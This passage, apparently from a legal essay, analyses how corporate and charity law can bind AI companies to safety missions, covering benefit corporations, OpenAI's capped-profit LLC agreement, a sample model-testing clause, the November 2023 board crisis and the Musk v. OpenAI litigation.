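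Dorff's best reply is that rules can influence directors even when nobody can enforce them. Company lawyers still tell directors they must maximise profits, and Dorff thinks boards tie executives' pay to the share price partly because they see this as their duty. Telling directors they have a different duty could therefore change what they do. That is plausible for a board with doubts about a risky release, since a director who wants to delay it can point to the charter, but much less plausible for a board that has already decided to put growth first.

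xAI is a poor advertisement for reinforcement. Employees and customers can hold a company to its status only if they know what that status is, and the press was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation a year after it had stopped being one. But Dorff's claim is about companies with a sincere purpose, and one company that adopted the standard wording and left within about a year can't refute it. Lévesque offers broader evidence for Joo's side, having compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest despite their different structures.

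In *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, Brett McDonnell (2025), another law professor, worries that honest founders gain little by telling investors they can sue if the mission turns out to be a lie, because the suit would probably fail. That also lets profit-seeking founders adopt the same label and damage its reputation. McDonnell wants stronger enforcement now, even if fewer companies choose the form, while Dorff would wait until the form is more common. For AI, McDonnell has the better argument about timing, because a few companies are already making the decisions that matter most.

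Stronger rules might make it harder to raise money, though. *A Tall Order* (2025), an essay by Dana Brakman Reiser, argues that Britain's community interest companies, which limit dividends to investors, better earn the public's trust. According to Dorff, Brakman Reiser accepts that such limits may keep companies from attracting enough capital to grow. That would be a serious problem for a company that needs billions of dollars for computing power.

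### Letting the state enforce the benefit

Under the model law, states have no authority to act when a benefit corporation neglects its public benefit. Some reformers would give that power to attorneys general, who already police charities. An attorney general would not need to own stock or expect a profit from the case, and could act for people who have no right to sue, such as Patagonia's workers. An attorney general can also usually demand documents before filing a lawsuit, which would remove one of the biggest obstacles shareholders face.

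Critics reply that charities accept this supervision in return for tax exemptions and donors' money, while benefit corporations pay taxes and raise money from investors. They also object that benefit corporations' purposes are too vague for a public official to enforce fairly. An attorney general would be making a political judgment in deciding whether xAI's chatbot was good for society as a whole, and most attorneys general are elected politicians. An attorney general might sue an AI company because its model gave answers that voters disliked. Investors might avoid benefit corporations for that reason, and existing ones could vote to give up the status.

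These objections are strong against a general power to judge whether a company benefits society, but weaker against a power to enforce specific duties, such as publishing the annual report or keeping a measurable promise in the charter. A state could also require companies to announce publicly, before their shareholders vote, that they plan to give up benefit corporation status. Under such a rule, employees, customers and the press could have objected before May 2024 instead of finding out in August 2025, though no one outside xAI would have gained a vote.

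## OpenAI's capped-profit company: a mission in an LLC agreement

Benefit corporation laws make directors weigh a mission against profit. OpenAI went further from 2019 to 2025, when the contract among the owners of its for-profit business put the mission ahead of profit. That business was first a partnership and later a limited liability company (LLC).

### A charity with investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 with $1 billion in pledged donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions more for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit stayed in control.

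The partnership capped the return on those stakes. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor, and accounts of Microsoft's differ. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* puts it at 100 times Microsoft's investment. Legal scholar Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* cites a press rumour that it was 20 times.

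OpenAI also tried to limit the influence of money on the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI called the majority independent, but ProMarket points out that "independent" meant only that they held no equity in the for-profit business, so a close friend of the chief executive could have qualified.

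By 2024 the business belonged to OpenAI Global, LLC. According to the chart in Jones's *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, the nonprofit wholly owned a company that controlled OpenAI Global. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global directly. Employees and other investors held theirs through a holding company they shared with the nonprofit.

Tax law was one reason for this arrangement. Jones explains that a tax-exempt charity may share profits with private investors only in a venture that leaves the charity free to pursue the public benefit. Microsoft therefore had to accept that OpenAI did not owe it the usual duties to serve a business partner's financial interests.

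### The promise to investors

The promise appears on the cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the operating agreement of a Delaware LLC in the OpenAI group. The company existed to advance OpenAI's mission of ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Its duty to that mission and to the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It might never make a profit, and it could spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything.

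Investors accepted these terms when they invested, as the podcast Capitalisn't explained in *Profit or Purpose*. That gave OpenAI a defence that Craigslist's managers didn't have against eBay. If an investor had complained that OpenAI didn't pursue profit, the company could have pointed to a contract that described that possibility.

The promise was less useful to someone who thought OpenAI was pursuing profit too aggressively. Most of the notice only permitted the company to forgo profit. The reference to a "duty to this mission" went further, but the notice didn't specify what the duty required or who could sue over it. A board that released a model before its safety team had finished testing could have argued that the early release served humanity.

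### Freedom of contract

OpenAI could rank its mission above profit because Delaware lets the owners of an LLC write most of their own rules. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* sets a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". By default, an LLC's managers owe fiduciary duties much like those of corporate directors, but the operating agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate those duties. A corporation has much less freedom to change its directors' duties.

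The founders of an LLC can write a clause like this into its agreement: "The managers shall put the safe development of AI ahead of the members' financial interests." A manager who knowingly put the members' financial interests first would breach a duty, whereas a director of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may decide that profit outweighs the mission. But the founders could just as lawfully write: "No manager owes any duty to the Company or its members, and no manager is liable for any breach of this agreement."

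An LLC agreement can contain both a mission duty and a release from liability for breaching it. If the release covered only damages, the managers would pay nothing for a breach, but a court might still issue an injunction. If the release also eliminated the duty, a court would have no duty to enforce.

Even without a special clause, managers are not liable for a breach of fiduciary duty if they relied in good faith on the agreement's terms, unless the agreement provides otherwise. This helps a manager who gives up profit for a mission stated in the agreement, but also one who releases a risky model after reading a vague mission clause as permitting it.

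The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten term in every contract that stops one side from unfairly depriving the other of what they agreed to. Nor can it excuse a manager from liability for violating that covenant in bad faith. Suppose an LLC agreement requires a safety institute to test every new model, and the managers send the institute a version with its most dangerous abilities switched off. Even if the agreement doesn't expressly forbid this, a court could well find that everyone understood the institute would test the real model. The covenant would not help if the founders had never agreed to any tests, because judges use it to fill small gaps in an agreement and won't use it to add a mission.

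### Who can go to court

A member of an LLC can sue directly if someone breaks a promise made to that member in the agreement. Under Delaware's LLC Act, a derivative suit on the company's behalf can be brought by a member or by an assignee, someone who has acquired an economic interest in the LLC without becoming a member. The other conditions for a derivative suit are much the same as for a corporation's shareholders.

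The Act sets no minimum stake, so even a member with a very small interest can sue. If the suit succeeds, the court can order the LLC to pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal expenses.

Most of the people with these rights at OpenAI were poorly suited to enforce the mission. Microsoft and the other investors had reasons to want more profit. Employees held their stakes through the holding company, one step removed from the business. The nonprofit had the power and the motive to enforce the mission, but it already controlled the company and could give orders without suing.

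An LLC's creditors cannot bring a derivative claim, even when their own money is at risk. CML V lent money to JetDirect, a private jet company organised as an LLC. According to Potter Anderson's *CML V, LLC v. Bax*, JetDirect's managers approved several large acquisitions without up-to-date financial information, although they knew that its accounting systems had serious deficiencies. JetDirect became insolvent, and CML sued the managers on the company's behalf for carelessness, bad faith and self-dealing, but as a creditor it had no right to do so.

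If JetDirect had been a corporation, its creditors could have brought a derivative suit once it became insolvent. But in 2011 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the LLC Act limits derivative suits to members and assignees. CML argued that this made no sense, since the managers' failures were the same whatever form the company took. The court replied that LLCs and corporations offer different rights, and that an LLC's creditors can protect themselves by contract. A court would presumably also bar derivative suits by a customer, an employee without equity or a safety charity.

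Another part of Delaware's LLC Act still allows an operating agreement to grant rights to someone who is not a party to it. After *CML*, an agreement probably can't let an outsider bring the company's own claims, but it can give them a direct right to enforce a particular promise.

The founders could also make the outsider a member of the LLC. Under the Delaware Code, a person can become a member without paying anything or receiving any economic interest. A research institute admitted on those terms could bring derivative suits and would have no financial reason to favor profit over the mission.

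Members also have a right to information about the company for a purpose related to their interest as members. But managers may withhold trade secrets and anything they believe in good faith would harm the business if disclosed, which could easily include the results of a dangerous model's safety tests.

Judges have been more willing to allow a drastic remedy, winding up the company. Justia's summary of *In re Carlisle Etcetera LLC* (2015) describes two investors who fell out and could not agree on a buyout. One was only an assignee, so it had no statutory right to ask for the LLC's dissolution. The court used its traditional power to prevent unfairness and let it ask anyway. A safety-minded investor would rarely want to dissolve the company, but a deadlock over the mission might eventually leave no better option.

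### The public benefit LLC

Founders who don't want to design all this themselves can use a ready-made form, the "statutory public benefit LLC," which is a for-profit LLC that must name at least one specific public benefit. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Proposed Amendments to Delaware's LLC and LP Acts* (2018) described it as a development that might interest social entrepreneurs.

Most of its rules match those for PBCs, including the balancing requirement, the safe harbor for managers' decisions, the report every two years and the absence of any duty to outsiders.

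| | Delaware PBC | Public benefit LLC | Ordinary Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to the mission | Balance it with other interests | Balance it with other interests | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Stake needed to sue over the mission | 2% of shares, or $2 million of stock if that is less and the company is listed | 2% of the interest in profits, or $2 million if that is less and the company is listed | No minimum |
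| Damages from managers or directors | Usually none, because of an exculpation clause | None unless the agreement allows them | Depends on the agreement |

The Delaware Code applies the threshold for a public benefit LLC to a "derivative lawsuit". The PBC statute used similar wording until 2020, when the legislature extended that statute's threshold to every kind of suit over balancing. So it is less clear whether a member with less than 2% of a public benefit LLC could bring a direct suit.

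The members can use the agreement to make managers liable for damages. But the agreement can't remove the balancing duty while the company remains a public benefit LLC, because the statute overrides any term that contradicts it.

This rule might also have prevented OpenAI from making its promise in a public benefit LLC. A clause that always puts the mission ahead of profit is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires managers to balance the two, so a court could refuse to enforce it. Another section of the statute, the Delaware Code's *Accomplishment by other means* (2026), leaves founders free to pursue a public benefit through an ordinary LLC. The ordinary LLC is probably the better choice for founders who want the mission to come first.

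Delaware has also made it easier for a statutory public benefit LLC to abandon its public benefit. In 2021, *An Act to Amend Chapter 18, Title 6 of the Delaware Code* repealed the section that required a special vote to do so. The state had removed a similar rule for PBCs a year earlier.

Maryland, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Utah also have benefit LLCs, according to Barbera Corporate Law's *A Summary of Delaware Public Benefit LLCs*. Kansas and Oklahoma have almost the same balancing duty as Delaware (Kansas Legislature, *Limited Liability Companies*, 2023; PocketLaw, *Duties of members or managers*). Maryland has a weaker duty, which requires managers only to consider the effects of their decisions on members, workers, customers and the community (Maryland Code, *Duties of manager*, 2018).

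### Drafting a mission that someone can enforce

A founder who wants a stricter requirement than balancing might put the following section in an ordinary LLC's operating agreement. The company and the Institute, an independent safety laboratory, are fictional.

1. The Company will not release a new model until the Institute has run the tests in Schedule A and confirmed in writing that the model passed.
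2. The Institute may enforce this section in the Court of Chancery, whether or not it is a member.
3. The Court may order the Company to halt or withdraw a release. Any member who knowingly approves a release that breaks this section loses a tenth of their interest in the Company.
4. Nobody may amend this section without the Institute's written consent.

Although each part of this could still fail, it is much easier to enforce than a duty to humanity. A judge only has to find out whether the company released the model and whether the Institute had confirmed that it passed.

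The duty depends on the words "release" and "new model". Managers could avoid it by calling a much more capable system an update to an old one, using the system inside the company for a year without releasing it, or developing it in a sister company that never signed the agreement. A court might use the implied covenant to stop an obvious trick, but probably not to fill a gap that the founders could easily have foreseen.

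The tests in Schedule A will also go out of date. If the managers can revise the schedule, they can make the tests easier to pass. If the Institute can revise it, it can block any release it dislikes, and investors may refuse to invest. The clause has no deadline either, so the Institute could block a release just by being slow.

The right to sue is of little use if the Institute doesn't know what the company is doing. As an outsider, the Institute lacks a member's right to information, so the agreement should require the managers to notify it before each release and give it access to the model. The Institute might also come to depend on the company's fees, run out of money or lose interest. Adding a second enforcer, such as a committee of employees, would make enforcement of the clause less dependent on the Institute.

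The remedies have weaknesses. An injunction is at the judge's discretion and may come too late. The financial penalty is lawful, because Delaware lets an LLC agreement set penalties for members who break it, but it won't deter a hired chief executive who owns no interest in the company. A broad release from liability elsewhere in the agreement might also cancel the penalty, so the section should state that it overrides any such release.

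The amendment lock looks the most solid, but it has a serious flaw as written. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Campus Eye Management Holdings v. DiDonato* (2024) describes how a private equity firm got around a similar lock. Bruce DiDonato had sold the firm about 65% of an eye-care business but remained the manager of one of its LLCs, whose agreement could not be amended without the manager's involvement. When the firm tried to remove DiDonato by amending the agreement, the court ruled the amendment invalid.

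On the day of that ruling, the firm's representatives created a new LLC, merged it into DiDonato's and used the merger to rewrite the agreement. The court upheld this because Delaware allows a merger to amend an LLC agreement despite the agreement's own rules on amendment, unless those rules expressly cover mergers. DiDonato also invoked the implied covenant, but this failed because the statute already dealt with the question and left no gap for the covenant to fill.

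The founder should therefore extend the lock to any amendment "by merger, consolidation, division, conversion or any other means". It should also cover a sale of the company's models, because a buyer who had not signed the agreement could release them untested. Even then, the Institute could consent under pressure or waive its rights in exchange for a large donation. OpenAI's nonprofit board had strong powers to protect the mission, but its control failed in a way that no amendment lock could have prevented.

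### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chairman and quit the same day. By the next day, the board reportedly wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account.

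On November 20 Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the two men returned and the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. On November 22 Altman and Brockman returned to their old jobs, though neither got a seat on the new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director from the old board to stay.

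The board had every formal power it needed. It controlled the LLC and could choose its chief executive, while Microsoft had no seat on the board and the employees had no right to remove directors. If the board had refused to back down, it might have won any lawsuit over its decision. But it would have controlled a company with almost no staff, because a court will not order employees to stay.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The board cited Altman's lack of candour, not a disagreement over a particular model. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who traced the conflict to a split between commercial ambitions and the nonprofit mission, but the employees also appealed to the mission and accused the board of undermining it. The episode is much stronger evidence that a board can lose control of a company within days if the company's value lies in people who can leave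 and a rich competitor is willing to hire them.

Investors could not outvote the nonprofit, but they had a slower form of leverage. According to The Fletcher School, they provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without profit caps. This condition could make the nonprofit's structure very expensive to keep.

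### Weiss's case against special structures

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements like OpenAI's, which divide control and profits to put the public interest first. He thinks they protect the public poorly, mainly because money, computing power and knowledge give investors and founders influence whatever the documents provide. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in if the alternative is the company's collapse. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 fit this explanation.

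He also doubts that independent directors will make better decisions. Companies release unsafe products because they put profit first, but also because nobody notices the problem. An outsider with no financial stake is less tempted to ignore a danger but may know too little about the technology to see it.

Weiss objects that profit caps often don't work as intended. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to a new model or to find customers for its own services, and a cap on its returns doesn't limit those benefits. Investors near their cap also have little to gain from the company's future growth, so Weiss expects them to oppose expensive safety measures that would bring benefits only in the long run.

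The cap's effect on investors' decisions is uncertain. An investor who has nearly reached the cap can still lose everything if an accident ruins the company, so they might well prefer a cautious release. A cap as high as 100 times the original investment may not affect an investor's decisions at all for many years.

Weiss argues that safety-minded shareholders don't need an LLC or a PBC, because an ordinary corporation's charter or a shareholder agreement can give them a veto over important decisions. Unusual legal forms can also create tax problems and put off venture capital funds. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss writes that these problems will hurt most startups far more than famous ones like OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggests that such structures may publicize a company's commitment to safety better than they enforce it, though he doesn't call the idea hopeless.

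The best reply is that a veto lets a shareholder block a decision but doesn't change the directors' duties, which in an ordinary corporation still favour shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, argued that the LLC agreement created a contractual duty to advance the mission above all else, a duty that a PBC's directors would not have. The campaign is right on this point, and Weiss underrates the LLC. A corporate charter might reproduce part of that duty by restricting the company's purpose, as the judge in the Meta case suggested, but no court has tested such a clause on AI safety.

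His point about informal pressure also applies to the vetoes he recommends. A safety-minded shareholder who blocked a popular product could face the same threats from employees and investors as OpenAI's board did. This risk is a reason to rely less on one person's discretion and more on narrow, measurable duties, such as the testing clause above. Employees are less likely to revolt over the enforcement of a testing requirement than over the dismissal of a chief executive they admire, though a company under enough commercial pressure might still evade the test.

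Formal rights can matter even when their holders lose a confrontation. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the nonprofit's full control with a large shareholding. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after public criticism and while Elon Musk was suing to block the change. Because the nonprofit already had control, critics had something specific to defend, which they would not have had at an ordinary startup.

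The business became a PBC in October 2025, so any duty stronger than balancing now has to come from its charter or its agreements with regulators.

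## Musk v. OpenAI: a donor tries to enforce a charity's mission

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so anyone who thought it had betrayed its mission had to rely on charity law, which gives very few people the right to sue. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its largest early donors, brought *Musk v. Altman*, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own profit.

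### Charitable trusts and who can enforce them

A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a charitable purpose, such as education, research or relief of poverty. In California, where Musk sued, a charitable trust exists only if its creator, called the settlor, intended to create a trust, put property into it and gave it a charitable purpose.

Many gifts to charities don't meet this test. If someone gives a university $1 million with no conditions, the university can spend it on any of its ordinary activities, but if the donor gives the money for medical research, the university holds it in trust for that purpose.

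The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses the money, but a charitable trust benefits the public, so the state's attorney general normally enforces it. Donors traditionally cannot, because the money is no longer theirs and they have often taken a tax deduction for it. Judges have also worried that charities would waste donations defending against donors' lawsuits. But an attorney general's office has thousands of charities to watch and may never hear about a broken promise.

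The law therefore makes some exceptions:

- **Rights kept in the gift.** A donor can attach conditions and decide who gets the money if the charity breaks them. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship in surgery that it had funded at UCLA. Under the terms of the gift, the money would pass to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the conditions.
- **A special interest.** A judge may hear someone whose connection with the trust is much closer than that of the general public. The category has no precise limits.
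- **Directors of the charity.** In *Holt* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of an osteopathic college's trustees sue to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school.
- **The attorney general's permission.** California's attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to bring the case.

Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, so he couldn't sue as a director. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join his lawsuit. He therefore had to persuade the court that a donor could sue.

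### What Musk gave, and on what terms

Musk's complaint alleged that he gave $44 million in cash alone, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and Fortune (2025) rounded the figure to $45 million. The evidence gathered before trial supported a lower total of about $38 million, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed among the undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). That total includes $12.7 million of rent for OpenAI's offices, so the rent doesn't explain the difference.

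Lovely points out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that no contract or gift agreement recorded any restrictions on Musk's donations. Musk therefore had to prove his terms from emails and conversations. He said the terms were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source, meaning that anyone could use and modify it.

Musk's best evidence came from the autumn of 2017, when the founders realised that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. In September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, saying that otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance.

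But in his private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie." He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million by then, but he kept paying the rent until September 2020.

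Neither of Musk's two terms was a promise of safety. Some people who worry about AI would prefer that a laboratory not publish its most powerful models at all, so even a complete victory for Musk might have enforced a mission that safety-minded donors would not have chosen.

### The early rulings

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court on August 5. In November he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case went on.

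Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust a "toss-up", so he hadn't shown he was likely to win. But she added that if they had, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", and she offered a fast trial. Joe Grundfest, a Stanford law professor whom Local News Matters interviewed, considered the ruling a win for Musk despite the result.

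In the same ruling she decided that a settlor could sue to enforce a charitable trust. Musk still had to prove that he was a settlor, which depended on whether his gifts had created a trust.

Twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk in April 2025 with an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity". Some had worked at OpenAI long after Musk left and probably knew more than he did about how it had changed. But the brief gave them no claim of their own, so they could not have continued the case if Musk had settled.

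OpenAI tried again to end the lawsuit before trial. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing, that no charitable trust existed and that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026.

Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning on standing relied on a change in the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. The second edition, from 1959, did not allow settlors (the people who create a trust) to enforce a charitable trust. The third edition does, because donors have reasonable expectations and charitable trusts need more enforcement. *Holt* had relied on the second edition, but she found that California courts now look to the third.

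OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given it the money directly. He had used a sponsoring charity and then donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend later where the money should go. The fund legally owns the money and can ignore the recommendation. Gonzalez Rogers thought it was enough that Musk had recommended OpenAI and the funds had paid. She wrote that a contrary ruling would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

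Finally, she applied California law, even though OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because the nonprofit had built up its charitable assets and did most of its work in California. A charity may therefore be unable to avoid California's broader standing rules by incorporating elsewhere.

This is the most useful part of the case for future donors, but it may not hold up. A federal trial judge was interpreting state law, and other judges don't have to follow her interpretation. The California Supreme Court has not directly decided whether a donor who kept no rights in a gift can sue.

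OpenAI argued that there was no trust because Musk had only supported its general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a trust's purpose can be broad and can match what the charity already does, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research. Whether Musk had attached his two terms to his donations was a question for the trial.

Four claims against OpenAI survived: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (deception by someone who owes a duty of trust) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). A claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach also survived. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

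### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. By the end, the jury had only the trust claim, the unjust enrichment claim and the claim against Microsoft to consider. The nine-member jury was advisory, so the judge would take its verdict as guidance and decide the case herself.

Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's money had come with no conditions, and that the nonprofit's stake in the business, worth about $200 billion, made it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

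Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A shareholder suit over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against other interests could not realistically lead to remedies like these.

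The jury heard very little about whether OpenAI's technology was safe. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a court might one day hold a trial over whether AI had damaged humanity, but "that is not this trial." She had good reason to limit this evidence, since the claim depended on the terms of Musk's gifts, but the limits kept the trial from becoming a public examination of OpenAI's safety record.

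On the morning of May 18 the jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026), so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jurors didn't decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone had broken it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business should bar him from relief, as OpenAI argued in its "unclean hands" defence.

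Each side overstated what the verdict meant. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the jury had found that Musk was saving his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. But the jury decided when the time for suing had run out, not why Musk waited. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", but it implies that he knew, or should have known, the essential facts years before he sued.

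Gonzalez Rogers announced the dismissal in court and said that a brief written ruling would follow, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge had hinted an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which someone learned of a wrong is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he showed that the court used the wrong legal test for when the time limit began. Even then, OpenAI could argue again that he had no standing.

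### How the time to sue ran out

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, so that people don't have to defend themselves over events witnesses have forgotten. Musk sued on August 5, 2024. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, so the cutoff dates were August 5, 2021, and August 5, 2022, respectively. The cutoff date for the claim against Microsoft was November 14, 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

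The limitations period can start when the plaintiff discovers the wrong, or has good reason to, rather than when the wrong occurs. The outcome therefore depended on what Musk knew, and because the evidence on that conflicted, Gonzalez Rogers could not settle the question before trial.

| Date | What happened | What Musk knew |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | The founders discuss a for-profit company | He suspected a swindle, then received assurances |
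| August 2018 | Altman drafts terms for a for-profit partnership | Altman sent him the draft; he didn't reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the partnership, which takes over its staff and nearly all its intellectual property | He saw a draft announcement, but there is no evidence that Altman told him about the transfer of assets |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | The investment was public |
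| September 2020 | The press reports Microsoft's exclusive licence for the GPT-3 model | He wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| August 2021 | Cutoff for the trust claim | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | He said this deal revealed the full breach |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit | |

Musk's September 2020 comment was probably very damaging to his case, because it was much the same complaint he later brought to court, and he made it publicly eleven months before the cutoff. The jury gave no reasons, so it may have relied on something else.

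Musk's account of the delay had some support. OpenAI had presented the partnership as a way to pay for its mission, and Altman had told him that its investors knew they should "never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told him the profit cap exceeded $250 billion. When Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI replied that he should have done so earlier, but it could have answered a 2019 suit by saying that the nonprofit was still in control and had lost nothing.

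Any mission can erode this way. Suppose an AI company shortens its safety tests one year, lets its product managers overrule the safety team two years later, and closes the team two years after that. A plaintiff who sues after the first change can't show much harm, but if they wait for the third, the company will argue that they sued too late because its direction had been obvious for years. They could reply that closing the team was a new breach with its own deadline. California courts sometimes accept that argument, but a court might then leave the earlier changes in place. Shareholders face a similar problem, because Delaware courts usually allow three years for a claim that directors breached their fiduciary duties.

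California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the state could still have challenged the 2019 transfer after Musk's deadline to sue had passed. Instead, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms with OpenAI in 2025.

A donor can avoid much of this trouble with a written agreement. It could require the charity to report every change in its structure and define a breach as a specific event, such as the nonprofit losing the power to appoint the company's board. Delaware also lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 set their own deadline for suing, up to 20 years. If a dispute has already begun, the two sides can agree to pause the deadline for suing while they negotiate. In 2017 Musk could have asked for any of these protections before paying another month of OpenAI's rent, but he accepted assurances by email.

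### Donors who are also rivals

Musk founded xAI about a year and a half before he filed the federal case, and he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI while the case was under way. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field while blaming the field's dangers on OpenAI's for-profit structure.

There is a serious case for barring rivals from bringing these suits. Even if a rival loses, it can benefit from obtaining internal documents, frightening investors and occupying a competitor's managers. A charity has to pay for its defence with money meant for its mission. A rival may also ask for the wrong remedy. Dismantling OpenAI's business would have helped xAI, but it might have left the nonprofit with much less money for its work.

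On the other hand, few people without a commercial motive could have paid for this case, which made public Brockman's notes and details of the asset transfer and profit cap that OpenAI had not widely publicized. Whether a charity kept its promises also doesn't depend on who sues, and Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk's motives as separate from that question in her March 2025 ruling. Donors are a much smaller group than the general public, so letting them sue would not let everyone who dislikes a charity take it to court.

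Courts can prevent donors from getting rich by suing if they award any money to the charity, and in April 2026 Musk asked for his damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. A rival could still sue to cause disruption. Requiring the attorney general's permission would screen out more of these badly motivated suits, but it would also leave the decision with an office that may have ignored the problem.

A reasonable compromise would let donors enforce specific written terms on their own but require them to get permission to enforce anything vaguer. Musk would have needed permission because he gave his $38 million without a gift agreement. That seems fair, though the public might never have seen the evidence.

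Dissenting directors are usually better plaintiffs than donors, because they know what the charity is doing and seldom own a competitor. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and they lost their seats when he returned. Three months earlier, the California Supreme Court had held in *Turner v. Victoria* that a charity's director who sues while in office can continue the case after leaving the board. If Toner and McCauley had sued before they left, they could probably have continued their case, provided they had funding. Instead, jurors heard from both of them as witnesses in Musk's case.

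## OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue OpenAI because supervising charities is part of their job, whereas Elon Musk had to persuade a judge that a donor could sue. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), but only after OpenAI accepted terms that go well beyond what the PBC statute requires.

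### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in this case means everyone. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal.

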